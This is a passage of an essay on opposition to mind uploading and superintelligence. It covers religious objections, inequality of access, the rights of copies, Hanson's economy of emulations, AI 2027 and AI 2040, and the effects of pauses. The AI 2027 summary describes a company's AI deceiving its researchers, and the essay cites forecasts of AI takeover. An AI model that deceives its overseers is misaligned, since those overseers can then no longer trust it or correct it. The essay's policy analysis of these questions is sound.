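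Defenders of uploading can answer that it would extend life rather than resurrect the dead. The Brain Preservation Foundation suggests that an afterlife could begin only when the information in a brain is finally lost, so an upload would have "more life, prior to an afterlife". A successful heart operation similarly gives a patient more life. The foundation reports that people of several faiths are already in frozen storage in the hope of being revived if God permits. In the foundation's replies, the writer recalls that his mother, a Christian, would gladly have preserved her memories for her children but would not have wished to be revived.

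This is a good answer to the charge of blasphemy, since an upload who expected to die eventually and meet God would not be claiming to be a god. But it changes the definition of death. Catholics believe that the soul leaves the body when the body dies. If a patient's soul has been with God for fifty years when engineers switch on the emulation, Catholics would have to say who is in the computer. The foundation is confident that the leading religions will reform their beliefs if brain preservation becomes common. It offers no evidence for this, and the Catholic Church has maintained its opposition to IVF for nearly four decades while most of its American members accepted the treatment. The foundation also wrongly suggests that uploading would not conflict with many Eastern traditions because they have no belief in an afterlife. Most Hindus and Buddhists expect to be reborn, and some might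 regard an upload as a person refusing to move on to the next life.

Religious transhumanists go further and argue that God wants people to use technology against death. The Christian Transhumanist Association holds that Christ calls his followers to take part in renewing creation, which includes working against illness, hunger, injustice and death. Its members point out that Jesus healed the sick and never told them to accept their limits. The Mormon Transhumanist Association counts science among the means God has ordained for people to become immortal and godlike. Mormon teaching supports this view by holding that faithful people can become like God and that spirit is a refined kind of matter. But it also says that spirits need a resurrected body of flesh and bone to be fully happy, and software alone would not provide one.

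Neither association speaks for a church. They disagree with the Vatican about whether God leaves the defeat of death partly to humans. A successful upload would not settle the disagreement, because the associations could still see it as obedience and the Vatican as pride.

### The charge of a hidden soul

Critics also accuse uploading's supporters of contradicting themselves. Most supporters are materialists, who deny that people have souls, yet they speak of moving a person's essence from one body to another as if it were a soul. Mladin calls this implicit dualism, an unstated belief that mind and body are separate things.

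Supporters reply that a pattern can move from one physical medium to another without existing apart from both, as a song can move from vinyl to a phone. Chia reports that the philosopher Eric Steinhart compares the mind to the shape of a ball. The shape is not the same thing as the ball and cannot exist without some ball, but another ball can have it. Chia accepts that this differs from Plato's view, in which a soul can exist without a body, but he still considers the supporters partial dualists because they think that one body will do as well as another.

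The charge of contradiction fails because two things can be the same in one respect and still be two things. Two copies of a novel are the same novel but different books, and if someone burns one, that book is gone but the novel survives. The supporters' case depends on people being like novels, while their critics think people are more like books. Neuroscience doesn't settle which comparison is right.

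People who believe the soul can leave the body cannot object that a mind could never exist apart from its body, because they think it does so after death. Turing argued that God could give a soul to a machine. If so, God could presumably also move a person's soul into a machine along with their memories. Believers may doubt that he would, but talking to the upload would not tell them whether he had.

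### Who would escape death

The International Theological Commission fears a division between an enhanced humanity with the means to live for ever and an older humanity "doomed for extinction". It asks who would decide which group each person belonged to. It also warns that such dreams draw money and attention away from people who are suffering now, and that the poor would become "collateral damage".

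Most Americans have shared the worry about access. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 adults about medical treatments that would let the average person live to at least 120. By 51% to 41%, respondents thought such treatments would be bad for society, and 56% would not want them for themselves. While 79% said everyone who wanted the treatments should be able to get them, 66% expected only the wealthy would. Black Protestants viewed the treatments more favourably than white evangelicals or white Catholics did. Since most people in all three groups expect an afterlife, that belief cannot easily explain the difference.

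That survey is now old, and it was about living longer in an ordinary body. In a late 2021 Pew survey, 57% of Americans thought widespread use of brain chips to improve thinking would widen the gap between rich and poor, and 10% thought it would narrow it. Mladin reports that in a 2023 British poll for Theos, 67% did not want to create a digital version of themselves that could live on after they died, though many may have imagined a chatbot rather than an upload. Nobody seems to have asked a national sample who would get access to uploading.

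Defenders of uploading usually reply that prices fall. The foundation expects scanning to become steadily cheaper, and notes that the energy a computer needs per calculation has halved every 1.6 years since the 1950s (the pace has slowed since about 2000). Genome sequencing is an encouraging precedent, since the first human genome cost about $3 billion and within twenty years a laboratory could read one for less than $1,000.

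The cost of scanning a human brain would have to fall on that scale before most people could afford it. A brain has a volume of about 1.4 million cubic millimetres, so mapping one at even a dollar per cubic millimetre would cost $1.4 million. A $100,000 scan would require a cost of about seven cents per cubic millimetre.

Prices also do not fall by themselves. In the late 1990s, drugs that kept people with HIV alive cost more than $10,000 a year. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a combination for $350 a year, and foreign donors later paid for millions of patients. By then millions of Africans had died without treatment. IVF has no such mass programme in the United States, and a cycle there still costs about $15,000, more than forty years after the first IVF birth.

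If uploading took twenty years to go from a luxury to an ordinary expense, more than a billion people would die before it became affordable, based on the foundation's count of about 57 million deaths a year. The best answer to this objection is brain preservation. If hospitals could store brains cheaply, poor patients could wait for the price of uploading to fall. But preservation would have to begin very soon after death, so people who die far from a well-equipped hospital would still lose their chance. The foundation acknowledges that affordable, medically supervised preservation does not yet exist.

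Falling prices would help least with the cost of running an upload after the scan. A patient pays for the scan once, but the upload needs electricity, hardware and maintenance for as long as it runs. In the comedy *Upload*, residents who run out of credit end up in a kind of digital solitary confinement. A company could shut down a real upload who missed a payment, unless the law required it to keep the upload running or at least store the file.

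Another reply does not depend on prices. Doctors perform heart transplants even though most of the world's patients cannot get one, and banning transplants would save nobody. By the same reasoning, it would be wrong to let some people die merely because others must. This argument is persuasive as long as the survivors do not harm everyone else.

### Power without succession

Death limits how long anyone can hold power. It ends the rule of dictators whom nobody could depose, and it divides fortunes among heirs and the state. Someone who invested $1 million at 4% a year above inflation, and spent none of it, would have about $50 million after a century and $2.5 billion after two. A founder who never died could keep control of a company for that entire time. People who upload early could therefore gain an advantage that would persist even after uploading became cheap.

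Governments could respond with term limits, taxes on old fortunes and compulsory retirement. They already deal with owners that do not die, such as universities, companies and the Catholic Church. But those institutions change their leaders, and the people who would lose from new rules might be the ones who write them.

The same worry applies to ideas. The Brain Preservation Foundation expects long-lived people to go on discarding outdated beliefs, through what it calls "little deaths" within a single mind, but evidence from science suggests that this may not be enough. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that when a leading researcher in a field of biology died early, publications by outsiders rose by about 8%, and many proved influential. Uploads might not have ageing brains as the leading researchers did, but the researchers'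 seniority may have kept newcomers out more than their age did.

People who expect to be alive in 2300, however, have a selfish reason to care about the climate and the soundness of institutions. The foundation predicts that societies where many people choose preservation will plan further ahead. That prediction is plausible but has no data behind it. The International Theological Commission objects that transhumanists have little interest in new births. If old people never died, there might be less room for children, or less desire to have them.

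### Who owns a copy

An upload would depend completely on whoever controlled the computer it ran on. An owner could copy it, pause it, alter its memories or make it suffer without leaving a mark. An employer might run thousands of copies of one good worker and delete them when the job was done.

The foundation replies that ethical societies would require consent: copying and revival would have to be voluntary and to some degree reversible, and an unhappy upload should be able to shut itself down and wait for something better. These rules are sensible, but copying complicates consent. If a woman agrees that a copy of her will work for a day and then be deleted, the copy will remember agreeing, but by that evening it is the one facing deletion and may have changed its mind. The foundation imagines that copies would merge again instead of being deleted, and that the losses would feel like growth,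 but a copy that disagreed would need a legal right to refuse.

Such rights would require the law to treat some software as a person. Pope Leo's worry that this would obscure human responsibility could apply to uploads as well as to AI systems, but Catholics have not settled what they would owe an upload. Someone who is sure that the patient has died could still think it wrong to torment a conscious upload.

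## How opposition could change the course of the transition

Objections to superintelligence and uploading, sound or not, could affect the transition, the period when these technologies begin to reshape economies and governments. Since the 1990s, writers have imagined a world war between builders and opponents, an economy of copied minds, and a hated AI company that presses on with the president's support. We can compare the assumptions in these stories with how people have behaved so far, though the stories are not evidence of what will happen.

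### A war over godlike machines

The most violent forecast comes from *The Artilect War* (2008) by Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who was then trying to build an artificial brain in China. He predicted that humanity would split over "artilects", machines with trillions of trillions of times the mental capacity of humans. Cosmists would want to build artilects, almost as a religion. Terrans would want to stop this, for fear that artilects would exterminate humans as pests. Cyborgs would want to become artilects by adding parts to their own brains, and Terrans would treat them as enemies too.

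As robots become cleverer, political parties form around the question. Opponents then assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and burn robot factories. The Terrans know that nobody could defeat an artilect once it existed, so they plan to strike first, and the Cosmists arm themselves in response. Late in the century, the Terrans seize the world government and begin killing Cosmists. The Cosmists fight back, and billions of people die.

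If each side believes that waiting favours the other, and neither trusts a promise to stop, both have a reason to strike first. But a world government that the Terrans could seize would also be strong enough to close the factories without killing anyone. De Garis estimated the death toll by extending a trend from the Napoleonic Wars through the two world wars, a method that cannot predict whether this dispute would cause a war at all.

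His evidence for an even split is also weak. He asked audiences at his talks whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction, and usually between 40% and 60% said yes. People who attend such talks are not typical, and raising a hand in a lecture hall doesn't show that someone would kill for the cause. In the American polls of September 2026, at most 8% wanted AI to move faster. The builders would have the support of companies and perhaps governments, but not of half the population.

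The two sides might also separate. According to Finney's *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997), de Garis, in his early views, and Hans Moravec both imagined the builders escaping into space and leaving the Earth to everyone else, though Moravec expected this to bring only temporary stability.

### An economy of copied minds

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) assumed that scientists would learn to copy brains before they could write software as intelligent as a person. Uploads would then be the only machines able to do most human jobs, and a company could copy the upload of a trained adult as fast as factories could supply computers.

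In his example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer. She may agree if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living, even if it had to borrow money to buy its own computer. As long as lawyers earn more than that minimum, she has a reason to make another copy, and every copy competes for the same work. Wages therefore fall to the lowest that any such lawyer will accept. This would happen even if most uploads refused to copy themselves, because a few willing ones could fill the whole profession.

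Hanson later told Gizmodo that an upload's wage would settle at the cost of running its computer, plus the cost of its training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two suitable uploads to compete. Suppose, for illustration, that the computer costs $2 an hour and training a lawyer costs $1 million. The training would cost $10 per copy if 100,000 copies shared it. Human lawyers would then be competing with equally skilled uploads who could work for little more than $2 an hour.

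Hanson expected fierce resistance to uploads, since voters already disliked competition from foreign workers. He thought bans would fail, because some country would allow uploading, and even a world government might fail to detect secret copying. He preferred taxing uploads and compensating the losers, since total wealth would rise and almost everyone could gain. But he admitted that politicians often fail to make such deals, and warned that very heavy taxes, or laws treating uploads as property, might provoke a revolt.

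The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), found this future comforting for biological humans, arguing that uploads would dominate them no more than workers dominate shareholders. That is true for people who own shares or land, but those with only their labour to sell would depend on support from taxes or charity, much as the croppers did when shearing frames replaced them.

Hanson's weakest assumption today is that uploads will come before advanced AI. AI already does a lot of skilled work, while nobody can yet scan a whole human brain. But his argument about wages applies to any worker that companies can copy cheaply, including AI agents, which don't need a wage that makes life worth living.

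### Whether waiting makes emulation more dangerous

Hanson also argued against delaying uploading. Computers would keep improving in the meantime, so the first uploads after a long ban could run fast, copy themselves cheaply and take most of the jobs before anyone else was ready. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) similarly concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They suggested, less confidently, scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, which might produce a larger initial population of emulations.

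If they are right, banning the scanning of human brains while computing and neuroscience carried on would be risky. Such a ban would also be easy to pass at present. But legislators could use the delay to decide whether an upload may own property or refuse deletion, and those laws would be much harder to write once companies owned millions of uploads.

Eckersley and Sandberg thought the danger also depended on computer security. Emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could control who used their processors, but it could destabilise relations between countries if thieves could easily take computing time. They tentatively favoured open research because they thought engineers could keep the computers secure. That view looks more doubtful now that AI agents have intruded on several organisations' systems, as they did in 2026. Thieves might also steal an uploaded person, and Hanson feared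 that pirates who captured one upload could force millions of copies to work as slaves.

### Public anger in *AI 2027* and later scenarios

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Late in 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. By July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. The White House knows that AI is unpopular but fears losing to China, so it offers job training and unemployment insurance and keeps racing. Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided and too poorly informed to intervene.

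In a story summarized by TBPN Digest (2025), a company called OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself, so the public's understanding of AI falls further behind. Researchers then discover that the company's AI has been deceiving them, which causes an outcry, and officials have to choose between slowing down and racing on. Years of general dislike of AI had achieved little before this specific revelation forced a decision.

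The scenario was right that Americans would grow more negative about AI while their government kept describing it as a race. But it contains little about local politics, and the opponents who won most in 2026 were people voting against data centres.

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the story, has since published *AI 2040* (July 2026), a scenario it would like to see, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Voters have more influence in this scenario than in the earlier story, and presidential candidates "try out increasingly dramatic ideas on the campaign trail". Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's researchers think people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, calls joint regulation with China the linchpin of the plan, because American officials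 will not slow down if they expect China to continue.

One reader of *AI 2040* commented that most politicians see AI and China as separate issues. Candidates competing to offer the simplest answer might promise to take over the AI companies instead of negotiating a treaty. The forecasters gave their plan a 3 to 15% chance, according to Timewell.

The plan could also be unpopular if it succeeded. In their introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, Rodriguez and Cox write that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, even with the slowdown. Most Americans in the Blue Rose poll rejected a world without work, so a treaty that dealt with their fears could still lead to a future they did not want.

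Public anger could also grow without superintelligence. *AI doomsday?* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which AI layoffs reduce consumer spending, unemployment rises further and social upheaval follows by 2028. The Centre for Future Generations imagines a backlash in which AI progress has stalled but openly available systems fuel cyberattacks. These are more believable causes of mass protest than a warning about future machines, because people who have lost a job or their savings have experienced the harm themselves.

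### A lasting halt

Opponents could affect the real transition in at least six ways. The most ambitious is to secure a ban that lasts for decades. Every country able to build superintelligence would have to join, and inspectors would need a way to detect violations. Inspection is feasible at first, because the most powerful models need huge data centres, which are hard to hide. But *AI 2027* cites an estimate that the price of a given level of AI falls about fiftyfold a year. Even if the price fell much more slowly, a limit on large data centres would eventually fail to stop dangerous systems.

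A ban on superintelligence would have to withstand pressure from companies and armed forces that expect to gain enormously from the technology, whereas the bans on reproductive cloning deprived few people of anything.

### A delay

A temporary halt is easier to arrange, but its effect depends on who else stops. Suppose the leading companies stop all work for six months, while rivals three months behind carry on at their usual pace. After three months the rivals reach the point where the leaders stopped and begin advancing the frontier (the most capable AI anyone has) themselves, so the frontier is delayed by only three months. When the leaders start again, they are three months behind. If everyone stops, the frontier is delayed by the full six months and the leaders keep their lead. A pause that rivals ignore therefore cannot delay the frontier by more than the length of the lead.

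The illustration assumes that a company that pauses does no research. In November 2026 Anthropic took a much narrower step, delaying the pretraining of its next model (the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text) by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model do what its makers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

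Forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought that delaying one Anthropic training run would make very little difference. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that their model put the median delay to dangerous capabilities at 2 to 3 days, and considers this a slight underestimate. The estimate is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continued while the run was on hold.

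Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build better ones. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays add up because the wait applies to every new model, but they stay fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates are similar but come from the same AI Futures Project model, so they don't independently confirm the result.

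Some critics want far more than the slowdown in AI development that Dario Amodei has proposed. Before Amodei gave any figures, Olle Häggström compared the proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström revised the slower speed from 50 to 85.

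Longer delays would require rivals to stop together. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

### A move to other countries

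Strict rules in one country could shift AI development to another that had the chips, electricity and skilled staff, and whose public objected less. An American company must obey American law wherever it keeps its computers, so moving a data centre abroad would not be enough. The company's owners and researchers would have to leave too, or a foreign rival would have to overtake it.

China already has such rivals. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so by the reasoning above a halt in America alone would usually delay the frontier by a year at most. The delay could be longer if Chinese companies depended on American discoveries or could not get enough chips. Amodei wants the United States to keep its limits on chip exports while seeking China's cooperation on safety.

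Uploading could move abroad more easily, because one clinic in a permissive country could serve patients from anywhere, as long as their governments let them travel and recognised the uploads when they came home.

### Secrecy inside companies

A company that fears protests or regulators might stop selling its strongest model and use it only for its own research. This would make sense if the model were worth more as a researcher than as a product, and if employees and officials kept quiet. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain restricts knowledge of its best work to a small group. It had promised to show models to Britain's AI safety institute before deploying them, but it counts only public releases as deployment, so the institute learns nothing. OpenBrain mainly fears spies, but a company worried about public opinion could keep its work secret in the same way.

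Laws that covered only products on sale would encourage this. Amodei's proposals would also require companies to assess risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Lifland supports both ideas. Employees can also break the secrecy, as Jacob Coxon did by resigning from Anthropic with a public warning, although those with valuable shares have a reason to stay silent.

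### A bargain over the gains

Governments could try to win acceptance by sharing the gains. In April 2026 Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives in New York, proposed an "AI dividend" in case AI displaced workers on a large scale, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Political groups backed by technology interests were spending heavily to defeat him, so at least part of the industry did not want to bargain with him.

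A dividend could end opposition only if most opponents cared mainly about who profits and trusted the payments to continue. Workers are in the best position to demand guarantees of payment while employers still need their labor. Even a generous and reliable dividend would not answer religious or fear-based objections.

### Violence and repression

De Garis expected assassinations and arson long before the war. In April 2026, the month of the petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's home, *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) reported that hostility to AI was starting to turn violent. More people might resort to violence if they came to believe that extinction was near and lawful protest had failed.

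Attackers would struggle to stop AI, because several companies in different countries are building it. Attacks would more likely give those companies a reason for secrecy and governments an excuse to treat peaceful campaigners as a threat. Governments that considered AI vital to national security could repress opponents even if few were violent. In *AI 2027* the White House wiretaps OpenBrain's employees to catch spies, and the same powers could be used against whistleblowers. Riots do sometimes frighten people into concessions, as they probably did before the Reform Act, but the rioters themselves gained nothing from that Act.

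### Who would upload first

Individuals can refuse uploading even where the law allows it. If most people did, the first people uploaded would be a small and unusual group, perhaps dying patients, committed transhumanists and the very ambitious. They might also be slightly more manipulative than average, because Machiavellianism is weakly linked to approval of uploading. If one person in ten were manipulative and such people were twice as likely as others to volunteer, they would make up about 18% of the volunteers, still a minority.

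Copying could have a far greater effect. Hanson expected investors to lend money to capable people who would work for the lowest pay, and he thought that copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. Billions of uploads would then get their values from those few dozen people. Someone who insisted on a day of rest or time with her children would be a poor investment and might never be copied.

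Opponents who refused to upload but failed to stop others would therefore have very little influence over what uploads were like. A government could reduce the imbalance by limiting the number of copies or by recruiting the first volunteers from many parts of society. This would matter less if superintelligence came first, as now seems likely, because uploads would not be the most capable minds.

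### The speed of politics

Political change over technology has usually taken years. British MPs passed a law on embryo research 12 years after Louise Brown's birth. The European Union took six years to replace its unofficial halt on GM crops with new rules, and Germany closed its last reactors 48 years after farmers occupied the site at Wyhl. Even in Janesville, the vote that gave residents a veto came a year after the council approved a letter of intent.

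Many forecasts leave less time than that. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the forecasters thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed it down. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. If the earlier dates are right, the decisive period will be over before the US presidential election in November 2028.

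The forecasts could easily be wrong. The AI Futures Project expected a later date until it revised its estimates that month, and *AI 2027* allowed for events to unfold about five times faster or slower than in its story. If progress took ten years, voters would be able to respond in several elections.

Governments can also move quickly after a shock. Parliament made frame breaking a capital crime within weeks, and Merkel took eight reactors offline soon after the Fukushima accident. An American president could order a few well-known companies to stop, but an agreement with China would take longer. Officials in a hurry tend to use whatever plan is available, and the AI Futures Project has been preparing one. According to Timewell, it published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August, and Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee in September.

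### Whether opposition makes the transition safer

Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Public opposition could give politicians a reason to try. It could also help outside evaluators gain access to the companies, and give people some say over a change that will affect them all.

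In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he thinks it can be built safely. He also stresses the harm of waiting. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Patients who died during a delay would be as hard to identify as the people who died because Germany closed its reactors.

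The effects of a delay can be roughly compared using invented odds. About 57 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, a six-month delay would result in about 14 million more deaths. If the delay also reduced the chance of human extinction by 0.2 percentage points, it would save about 16 million of the 8.2 billion people alive, on average. On these figures, even a small improvement in safety would justify the delay. But a delay that did not improve safety would only add the 14 million deaths, and one that gave the lead to a more reckless company would be worse.

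The dispute is therefore mostly about how people would use the time gained by a pause, and whether their rivals would pause too. Opposition seems most likely to make the transition safer if it produces rules that bind every leading company and cover their unreleased models, and most likely to make it more dangerous if it restrains only companies that care about public opinion.

This calculation does not account for consent. Europeans refused GM food without having to prove that it would hurt them, and some opponents of superintelligence think the public should be able to refuse it in the same way, even if it is safe. But a shopper who avoids GM food chooses only for herself, whereas a country that blocked superintelligence would also deny its cures to patients elsewhere, and a country that built it would impose the risk on people who had refused it.
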